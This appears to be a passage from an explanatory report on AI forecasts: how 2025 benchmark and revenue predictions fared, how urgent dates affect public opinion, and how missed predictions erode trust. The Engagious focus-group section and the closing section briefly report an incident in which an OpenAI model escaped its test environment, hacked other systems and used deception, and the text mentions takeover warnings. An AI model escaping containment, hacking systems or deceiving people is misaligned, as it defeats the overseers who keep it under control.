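People who already expected rapid progress more accurately forecast results on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes them as mostly junior AI professionals who expected advanced AI soon. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

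| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended AI research problems (experts' reference solution = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
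| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement had already been exceeded by the end of 2024.

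The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many people expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given about $19 billion, still far short of $30.4 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for computer security, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Most of the error comes from the weapons question, where forecasters doubted that a model could give much help to people with only basic training.

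Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next year about as accurately as those who expected them later. A good forecast for the next year is therefore weak evidence of whether a person's date for AGI is right. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much a machine with those scores can do.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third of the 421, reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were somewhat too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low for revenue, which she had put at about $17 billion. Open Philanthropy found nearly the reverse in an earlier forecasting tournament, where people had underestimated benchmarks and overestimated other signs of progress, including economic ones to a lesser extent.

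For 2026 Cotra chose five tasks she gave AI an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed them in August. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad, both of which she had thought likely. It had also arguably produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, which she had thought unlikely, though several people doubted that it could write the paper without help. It was nowhere near able to organize a wedding for 100 guests, and it wasn't clear that it could manage a child's birthday party.

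Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. She warned that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Her forecasts are not due until 31 December, and she never recorded how many successes she expected by August, so the 30 to 50% figure is a rough judgement.

### Test scores, revenue and jobs

Todd's claim that nearly everyone underestimated AI is true of test scores and revenue, but not of jobs or economic growth. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or gross domestic product by now, and he reports that there hasn't been one.

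Sceptics and many optimists both predicted that AI would have little effect on jobs by now, so the lack of disruption can't show which side is right. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that AI would not raise economic growth by 2026, and AI 2027 also places the upheaval later. Second Thoughts argues that the two views differ little in their predictions until AI becomes far more capable. Lifland objected that useful evidence will appear sooner, though people will have to interpret it carefully.

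Revenue is the hardest of these measures to dismiss, because it records what customers are willing to pay. A company can train a model to do well on a particular test, and most tests consist of tidy problems with clear answers, unlike much real work. Second Thoughts calls AI revenue extraordinarily high for so young a technology but surprisingly low for one that does so well on tests. The gap between test results and revenue would make sense if customers were struggling to fit AI into their work, or if the tests overstated what it can do.

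So in late 2026 someone can truthfully say either that AI has beaten expectations or that it has barely changed the economy, depending on the measure.

### Claims still open on 6 December 2026

Several prominent people have made predictions that fall due within the next few years. Digg reported that in November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. He was already predicting AGI for the late 2020s two decades ago. If he keeps to 65%, his Brier score will be 0.12 if Minimal AGI arrives by then and 0.42 if it doesn't. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years.

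Some of these claims will be hard to grade. Amodei said only that AI "could" eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, so a strict grader may never be able to score his claim. AI 2027 assumes that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose, and it would need to define how much of a slowdown would cancel the forecast. The table leaves out the AI researcher Paul Christiano's warning of a "potential takeover" by AI within six to twelve months because it cannot be scored.

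| Speaker and date | Claim | Due date | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence by 2026, "for sure" | 31 December 2026 | AI is better than every person at everything, by his own definition |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" before 2028, over 50% likely | 31 December 2027 | One system can do the mental tasks that people typically can |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to replace human AI researchers, probably in 2027 | 31 December 2027 | A company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI |
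| Elon Musk, August and September 2026 | AI overtakes people by the end of 2027 or 2028 | 31 December 2028 | The same standard as his 2025 claim, unless he stated another |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI within two to three years | October 2029 | A system has the full range of human mental abilities; he suggests testing whether one trained only on knowledge from before 1912 could work out general relativity |
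| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years | May 2030 | Half as many of these jobs as in May 2025, with good evidence that AI is the main cause |

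## What an urgent date does to an audience

People who warn about AI often use urgent framing, presenting a change or danger as imminent to prompt attention or action. In the most direct test of whether an early date has that effect, the date made little difference. Other researchers found clearer effects when they varied the subject of a warning or who gave it.

### Automation by 2026, 2030 or 2060

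In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University surveyed 2,440 American adults and divided them at random into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses. One read that this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and another by 2060. The fourth read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

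*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that people who read any of the dates were more concerned about technological unemployment than people who read none. But earlier dates generally caused no more concern than later ones, and the texts did not change people's views on policy. The university's news story, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), describes the increase in concern as modest and says that only the 2060 date, taken by itself, significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible.

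This doesn't show that 2060 is more alarming than 2026, because two dates can have almost the same effect even if one passes a significance test and the other narrowly fails. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people. Two groups' answers to a yes-or-no question would then have to differ by nearly six percentage points before chance was an unlikely explanation. The survey could therefore have missed a small effect of the date.

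The result still counts against the common assumption that near threats alarm people more than distant ones. Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. The theory implies that losing a job in two years should feel much more threatening than losing it in 36 years.

The survey has other limits. Menon and Zhang questioned people only once, so their results can't show what years of repeated warnings do. They also did not test how much people trusted the experts in the text, so their explanation for the 2060 result is a guess. People who ignored the earliest date may also have been right, since AI has had no large effect on employment with a few weeks of 2026 left.

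Zhang had found something similar in three experiments before ChatGPT existed. Raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it (Berkman Klein Center, 2019).

American opinion has nevertheless changed since the 2024 survey. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In a Quinnipiac University poll reported in GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026), 30% feared for their own jobs, up from 21% a year earlier.

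Using AI may have changed more minds than reading forecasts did. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%. The figure was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. Among users, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even among people in the same broad occupation. This is a correlation, though, and worried workers may also use AI more to keep up.

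### Warnings without a date

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on how a message's outlook affects people. The experiment surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, with funding from the Italian province of Bolzano. Some people read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, while others read no statement. The table gives each statement's effect in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

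| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses when giving reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

A gloomy message can therefore make people want the government to act, but it had much less effect on which policies they supported. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one. This may be why Menon and Zhang, who asked about particular policies, found no effect.

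Battiston and colleagues also offered people real petitions on the website Change.org. About 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did. Most other studies of AI messages rely on what people say they think or would do, so this gap is a reason to treat their results with caution.

Headlines about future AI catastrophe do not seem to distract people from the harm AI is already doing, at least in the short term, although some critics worry that talk of catastrophe does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three University of Zurich experiments in which more than 10,000 participants in the US and the UK saw headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. According to the university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophe headlines increased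 fear of catastrophe, but people remained more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses.

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. On average, respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded, at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it.

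Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. But there was no comparison group, one of the researchers was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The event shows that some interested people respond to an hour of argument, but it does not show that a headline would persuade the public.

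Such studies can also be hard to interpret. AI Impacts polled Americans about arguments that AI is dangerous and found the first results so confusing that it ran the poll four times (*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*).

### Messages tested for campaigns

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about AI to find out which would lead people to act. The researchers worked for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wanted to build public pressure for AI regulation. They tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and people picked the most and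 least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

These scores are relative, because respondents had to choose a least compelling message even if all four would persuade them. A low score therefore doesn't mean that warnings about extinction have no effect. The test also compared subjects, not dates. Menon and Zhang's experiment was about jobs, the strongest subject in this test, and an earlier date still didn't help.

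Trippenbach and colleagues also held focus groups, which suggest why worry about jobs might not turn into support for policies. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs, but many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. They rarely saw the issue as political.

The researchers give three psychological reasons why extinction messages perform poorly. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. On this account, most readers find the fast progress in *AI 2027* unrealistic and dismiss it. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and did not test them in the case of AI. They discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which changed opinions about nuclear war. They argue that viewers could connect it with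 Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War.

Focus groups run by the research firm Engagious in July and August 2026 suggest that a real event can make a catastrophe easier to imagine. Conservative and liberal men and women turned dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

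For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and risks that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible.

Engagious does not name its client or say how many people took part. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the finding fits the message test, in which people also responded better to something concrete.

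The participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. *The AI Safety Majority*, which reports polling by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found majorities of 59% to 78% for government oversight of AI under every wording tested. If most people already support such policies, a frightening date can add less to that support.

### Confident and hedged forecasters

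Research on advice suggests that speakers who want to be believed should sound confident but don't need to hide their uncertainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 people, who received advice about an uncertain event and either rated it or chose between advisers. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind when advisers gave a range or a numerical probability, or said that one outcome was "more likely" than another.

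Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception. People disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added the word "probably". Musk and Mostaque both used that word in their predictions about AI. On this evidence, giving a number instead might have made a better impression.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) compared plain numerical forecasts with forecasts that came with a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value. In all but one of their studies, people were at least slightly more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when it came with a range, though not every difference was statistically significant.

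The size of a probability affects trust too. Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Ince found that people trust a forecaster who gives a team a 70% chance of winning more than one who gives it 30%, and assume the first has done more thorough analysis. Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015) quotes their explanation that people judge a forecast by how strongly it points to the event it mentions. This could give people with short timelines an unearned advantage, because someone who gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 may seem better informed than someone who gives it 30%. The second person could try stating the same forecast as a 70% chance that AGI won't arrive by then.

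Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers could also seem more expert when their confidence varied between predictions. The effect disappeared when the situation itself seemed highly certain.

Rude (2023) lists several other studies in which advisers gained credibility by giving a single, overly precise number, and some in which giving a range did no harm or helped. Rude suggests that the results may depend on what kind of uncertainty people think they face. For example, they might expect an expert to know the answer to a factual question but not the result of a coin toss.

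Most of this research is about sport, investments or products, where people soon learn who was right and the adviser usually doesn't sell the thing in question, so it may not fully apply to a company head's predicted date for AGI. The benefit of hedging may also come later. *Anchors aweigh*, a 2026 working paper from the Bank of England, describes a trade-off in which admitting uncertainty may weaken a forecast's immediate influence but protect the forecaster's credibility over time.

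### The case for urgency

AI has to compete for attention with problems that people can already see. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The group's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 31% disagreed. Of those, 36% thought other problems mattered more, and 22% thought AI was not a threat yet.

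An early date directly answers the "not yet" objection, but only about 7% of everyone asked (22% of 31%) raised it. An early date might also persuade some of those who put other problems first, since several of them described climate change or war as more immediate.

Menon and Zhang's experiment doesn't show whether an urgent date makes people give AI a higher priority, because the outcomes they reported were worry and support for policies. Someone can support AI regulation and still care more about ten other issues when they vote. Noah Wilson similarly argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that the public supports AI safety but does not see a crisis. An urgent date might move AI up people's list of priorities without changing their opinion of any policy. To find out, researchers would have to show people different predicted dates and then ask them to rank AI against other problems.

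Another argument is that governments need time. If a law takes three years to pass and come into force, a government that wants protection by 2030 has to start in 2027. Officials therefore have good reason to take early dates seriously, even at fairly low probabilities. The argument is weaker as a reason to stress those dates to the public, unless doing so speeds up the law, and the experiments provide little evidence that it does.

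There is also a moral argument for stating an urgent date. A forecaster who sincerely expects AGI in two years would mislead people by naming a later date because it sounds more respectable. No experiment can refute this argument, but honesty also requires giving the whole forecast, not just its most dramatic part. The title of *AI 2027*, for example, misled many readers about how confident its authors were.

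### The case against

People may not believe an early date. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

All three groups, including the public, expected AI to manage tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The typical member of the public thus expected task length to double within about eight months, but then to take around ten years to grow from three hours to eight, which is less than one and a half doublings. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people underestimate exponential growth, and this pattern is consistent with that. But people may also have had good reasons to expect progress to slow.

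Urgent warnings might also make people fatalistic, so that they believe the danger is real but see no point in acting. The evidence described so far gives this idea little support. In Menon and Zhang's survey, support for policies didn't fall when worry rose. In the petition experiment, the optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's willingness to sign by about three percentage points, the opposite of what we would expect if warnings caused fatalism. But the pessimistic statement was about jobs and promised to protect workers. A warning that everyone may die within three years could have a different effect.

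The remaining objection is that the speaker may benefit from the warning. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling describes such warnings as "part fundraising" and part justification for the companies' existence. If AI is powerful and dangerous, investors have a reason to back the few companies that promise to build it safely. Anthropic, whose CEO has often warned about AI, raised $30 billion in February 2026.

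But the same warnings can cost a company customers and encourage regulation. Several AI company heads privately told Axios they feared a movement to ban AI, and Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said some executives believe the warnings reflect genuine concern. The conservatives in the Engagious groups may have distrusted the executives or found the danger itself hard to believe. Giving people the same warning from a company head, an independent scientist and an unnamed expert would help separate the two explanations.

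Speakers can avoid some of these problems by arguing from how long preparation takes. Rethink Priorities suggests explaining why work on AI risk has to begin well in advance, an argument that doesn't depend on short timelines. For example, someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive in the 2040s, but sees a 10% chance of it by 2030, can still argue for starting now on a law that would take three years to put in place.

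## What a missed date does to trust

A simple calculation shows roughly how much trust a forecaster should lose by missing a date. Suppose that a careful speaker's dated claims come true half the time and a careless speaker's a tenth of the time. A listener who knows nothing about a new speaker starts at even odds between the two. Then the speaker misses a date. Careful speakers miss 50% of the time and careless ones 90%, so the chance that this speaker is careful falls to

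0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 36%

Each further miss multiplies the odds by the same 5/9, as long as one miss does not make another more likely. A hit changes the odds much more, multiplying them by 5, because careful speakers are five times as likely to score one.

| What the listener has seen | Chance that the speaker is careful | Chance that the next claim comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 30% |
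| One miss | 36% | 24% |
| Two independent misses | 24% | 19% |
| Three independent misses | 15% | 16% |
| Three independent misses and one hit | 46% | 28% |

These figures depend on how much the two kinds of speaker differ in accuracy. If careless speakers were right 40% of the time, one miss would lower the chance only to 45%.

A listener learns less from several missed predictions when the misses share a cause. Suppose someone predicts that by 2020 robotaxis will be common, taxi fares will halve and city car parks will close. All three claims depend on self-driving cars. If the cars don't arrive, the claims fail together, and the listener learns little more than from a single miss. The chance therefore stays near 36% instead of falling to 15%, as it would after three independent misses.

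The same applies to a group of speakers, such as the executives behind the eighteen failed driverless-car predictions on Brooks's chart. If we judged the car industry as one speaker and treated those misses as independent, the chance that it was careful would be about one in 40,000. But the executives were mostly making the same mistake about how hard driving is, so their eighteen misses are much weaker evidence than eighteen independent ones would be.

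This excuse works best for claims that people make at about the same time. Someone who misses a date and then promises the same thing for the following year, as Musk did with his cars, has had a chance to learn, so a second miss is new evidence.

A speaker who gave the event only a 20% chance should lose very little trust when it doesn't happen. If a careful speaker's 20% forecasts come true 20% of the time and a careless speaker's come true 10% of the time, one miss lowers the chance that the speaker is careful from 50% to 47%. Ten independent misses in a row would lower it to 24%, so repeated misses should eventually reduce trust even in a speaker who gives low probabilities.

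### Confident people who turn out to be wrong

People seem to blame confident speakers more for their errors. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues studied how people judge witnesses. In one experiment, as the British Psychological Society describes it, people found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than a hesitant one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the hesitant one more credible.

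In two later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that witnesses' credibility depended on whether they had been justified in believing what they said. An AI forecaster who had good reasons for a date that turned out wrong might therefore keep some trust, at least among people who hear those reasons.

All this assumes that listeners find out who was right. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. An invented adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, suggested a ten-pound range. Advisers were either about 95% or about 30% sure, and were either right or wrong five times in a row.

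People learned the true weight after each of these guesses. Among advisers who were wrong, they rated the confident ones less credible (2.23) than the hesitant ones (2.84). Advisers who were right got 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if hesitant. Being wrong also made advisers less persuasive, but the confident ones did not lose significantly more influence than the hesitant ones.

In a second study, 377 people did a similar task. Some were told how accurate their adviser had been, some were not, and some could find out by giving up a ticket in the prize draw. Sah and colleagues measured how far people moved their guesses toward the adviser's.

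| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Average move toward a confident adviser | Average move toward a hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% of the way | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| Costs a ticket | 77% | 54% |

The gap in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the gaps in the other two rows are statistically significant. Advisers' confidence also discouraged people from checking. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever paid for feedback, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one.

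Checking a prediction about AGI is hard because the listener has to find the original wording, settle on a definition and perhaps wait ten years. Sah and colleagues make a similar point about politicians and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague and too far in the future to assess. Their results suggest that a confident AI forecaster can keep a lot of influence after a wrong prediction simply because few people check it.

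How a speaker expresses confidence matters too. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose between a confident and a cautious partner for a test of reading emotions in faces, with a cash prize at stake. Some people read what the candidates had written about their own performance in a practice round. Others watched short videos in which the candidates gave only background facts, such as where they came from, but the confident one sprawled across the chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average in practice.

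| How candidates showed their confidence | Chose the confident one before the scores | Chose the confident one after the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 68% | 40% |
| Posture and voice | 69% | 67% |

A repeat with 201 people and a different task gave much the same result. Tenney and colleagues argue that a confident posture doesn't commit a speaker to a particular claim, so the speaker can plausibly deny having been overconfident. In a later experiment, a confident manner did damage the speaker's reputation when they tied it clearly to a claim that people could check.

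A company head who sounds certain on a podcast but says only that AI "may" or "could" do something has a similar defense. Tenney and colleagues did not test vague wording, but they cite research suggesting that indirect speech protects speakers in the same way. If so, forecasters who state a date and a probability risk losing more trust than those who never say anything checkable, even though specific forecasts are much more useful.

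In these experiments, people judged strangers within minutes, with no record in other fields to consider. A well-known forecaster has such a record, as well as admirers and critics. Someone who doubts Musk's predicted dates may still trust his judgement about AI because his rockets work.

### False alarms about the weather

In the false-alarm effect, people trust a warner less, or respond less to warnings, after earlier warnings did not come true. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this with a game. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details.

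The experiment used results from 354 students, who played the manager of a road-maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 of play money on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most players got advice from a computer, which recommended salting once the chance of freezing reached 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the group.

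| Computer recommends salt at | Warnings | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance (1 = same choices as without advice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose slightly as false alarms became rarer, but people's behaviour did not follow that pattern. People trusted the advice most at the 40% setting, yet they followed it no more often than chance agreement would produce. LeClerc suspects that the missed freezes put them off. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes LeClerc and Joslyn as calling their results the first evidence they knew of for a cry-wolf effect in a controlled experiment on weather decisions. They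 considered the effect moderate.

Showing people a probability helped more than reducing false alarms. Among people who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20 to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of their decisions. When the computer kept the 20% threshold but also displayed the chance of freezing, compliance rose from 1.11 to 1.20 and decisions improved. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though that increase could be due to chance.

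This supports giving probabilities with AI dates, but LeClerc also found that when the chance of freezing was about 17 to 23%, just high enough to justify salting, people who saw the probability salted less than people who saw only a temperature. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of disaster may therefore keep the audience's trust but fail to persuade them to prepare.

The game also gave people sixty quick lessons about one source of advice, while an AI forecaster's audience may get one every few years, often with an argument about whether the forecast failed. False-alarm rates in the game ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the game can't show how people would treat someone whose warnings had always been wrong.

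Evidence from real disasters is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares areas of the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured substantially more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms, after allowing for other differences. But Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, called the research on warning accuracy and public response "incomplete and inconclusive". According to the summary of Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026), however, false alarms generally don't make people less likely to respond well, as long as they understand the basis for the warning.

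That condition is hard to meet for AI. Most people know what a tornado is and roughly how forecasters spot one, but few know why a particular expert expects AGI in 2028 instead of 2040, and many people who make such predictions never explain their reasoning.

### Expired forecasts of climate catastrophe

Climate forecasts are closer to AI forecasts, because they concern events that are years away and have never happened. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, found 79 predictions of climate-related catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 had expired, and all 48 were wrong. These numbers come from their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021).

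The predictions resemble the AI record. The average predicted wait was 22 years in the 11 predictions from before 2000 and 21 years in the 68 later ones, much as in the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. About 43% of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty, and those were easier to find online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, compared with fewer than half for other people, so the forecasts that were easiest to find tended to come from the least qualified people.

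Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failed predictions undermine trust in climate science. That is plausible, but they counted predictions and search results and did not measure trust. Fischbeck argues that someone who sees many forecasts fail may stop taking new ones seriously. By the calculation above, that would be reasonable if the new forecasts came from the same people as the failed ones.

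Rode also points out that if a prediction of the end of the world came true, nobody would be left to record it. The record of such predictions will therefore consist entirely of failures, however high the risk was. This applies to predictions of human extinction by AI, but not to predictions of smaller disasters that people would survive to record, such as the loss of half of entry-level office jobs.

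They also point out that a climate forecast may get the physical change right and the human consequences wrong, because people adapt. The sea may rise as predicted without causing the predicted floods. Similarly, AI might learn to do a job on schedule without anyone losing that job. In that case, the failed prediction of job losses should lower our trust in the forecaster's economics more than in their knowledge of AI.

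### Have people who warn about AI cried wolf?

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, told a panel that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world had not ended.

There is a strong case for this charge even without a famous failed prophecy, because people have repeatedly warned that some new level of AI might be dangerous, and companies have then passed it without disaster. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld its full GPT-2 model as too risky to release, though the model now looks feeble. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, proposed strict rules for a class of models that it thought could threaten humanity if they pursued the wrong goals. The class started at 10²³ training calculations, and Meta had already released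 a model above that limit for anyone to download.

Other warnings are almost impossible to prove wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has repeatedly declined to give dates while arguing that AI could improve itself and overpower humanity suddenly, so years without a disaster don't disprove his warning. Critics add that people have feared many new technologies. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains would drive passengers mad, and in 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, in case it created a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

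People who defend the warnings reply that most of these examples are not failed predictions of an AI catastrophe. OpenAI worried that people would misuse GPT-2, for example to spread misinformation, not that it would kill everyone. Rules for large models are a precaution, and people can support them without predicting a disaster. The two best-known public appeals of 2023 also gave no date for a disaster. One called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the other ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

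Some critics also count forecasts that are not yet due as misses. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton predicted AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be judged wrong before 2043. Others blame careful researchers for what anonymous accounts or small protest groups wrote. Fear of the collider came mostly from outsiders, and physicists quickly corrected them, whereas Hinton and several other leading AI scientists are among those warning about AI.

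A warning that leads people to prevent the harm can also look like a false alarm. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits. When 2000 arrived with few serious problems, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

The most important reply is that a wrong date does not refute the danger. This is true, but missed dates can still give a listener good reason to worry much less. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that a forecaster understands AI well, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if the forecaster does and 10% if not. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 25%. With the success rates used earlier, one missed date lowers it to 21%, and three independent misses lower it to 14%, which would still justify a great deal of caution.

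How much a missed date should lower trust in a forecaster's other claims depends on the reasoning behind the date. If a forecaster expected AGI by 2027 because they thought AI would rapidly improve itself, and fears catastrophe for the same reason, a miss counts against the fear too. If the date came from a guess about computing power and the fear comes from a separate argument about machines' goals, the miss should hardly affect the fear.

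The reply is also weak because some dated warnings do seem to have failed, such as Miles Brundage's about 2025, and Musk's 2014 warning isn't counted as a failure only because it was too vague to score. A group that benefits from famous people's warnings also can't reasonably disown all of those people afterwards.

The comparison with the year 2000 bug is also weaker than it looks, because nobody can point to an AI catastrophe that regulation has prevented, as programmers could point to the faults they had fixed. The defence that a prediction is "not yet due" works only until its date passes. People who expect AI capable of taking over by the early 2030s will owe the public an explanation if it doesn't exist by 2035.

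On the evidence so far, the charge is fair against particular people who gave short, confident dates or set limits that existing models had already passed. It is much weaker against people who warn about AI as a group, because most of their dates have not arrived. The OpenAI model's escape in the Hugging Face incident also gives them some support, since it was more than a false alarm, though far from a catastrophe.

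### Has trust in AI forecasters fallen?

A survey could test Roose's claim that people are discounting the warnings, but none seems to have measured how much people trusted AI forecasters before and after a predicted date passed.
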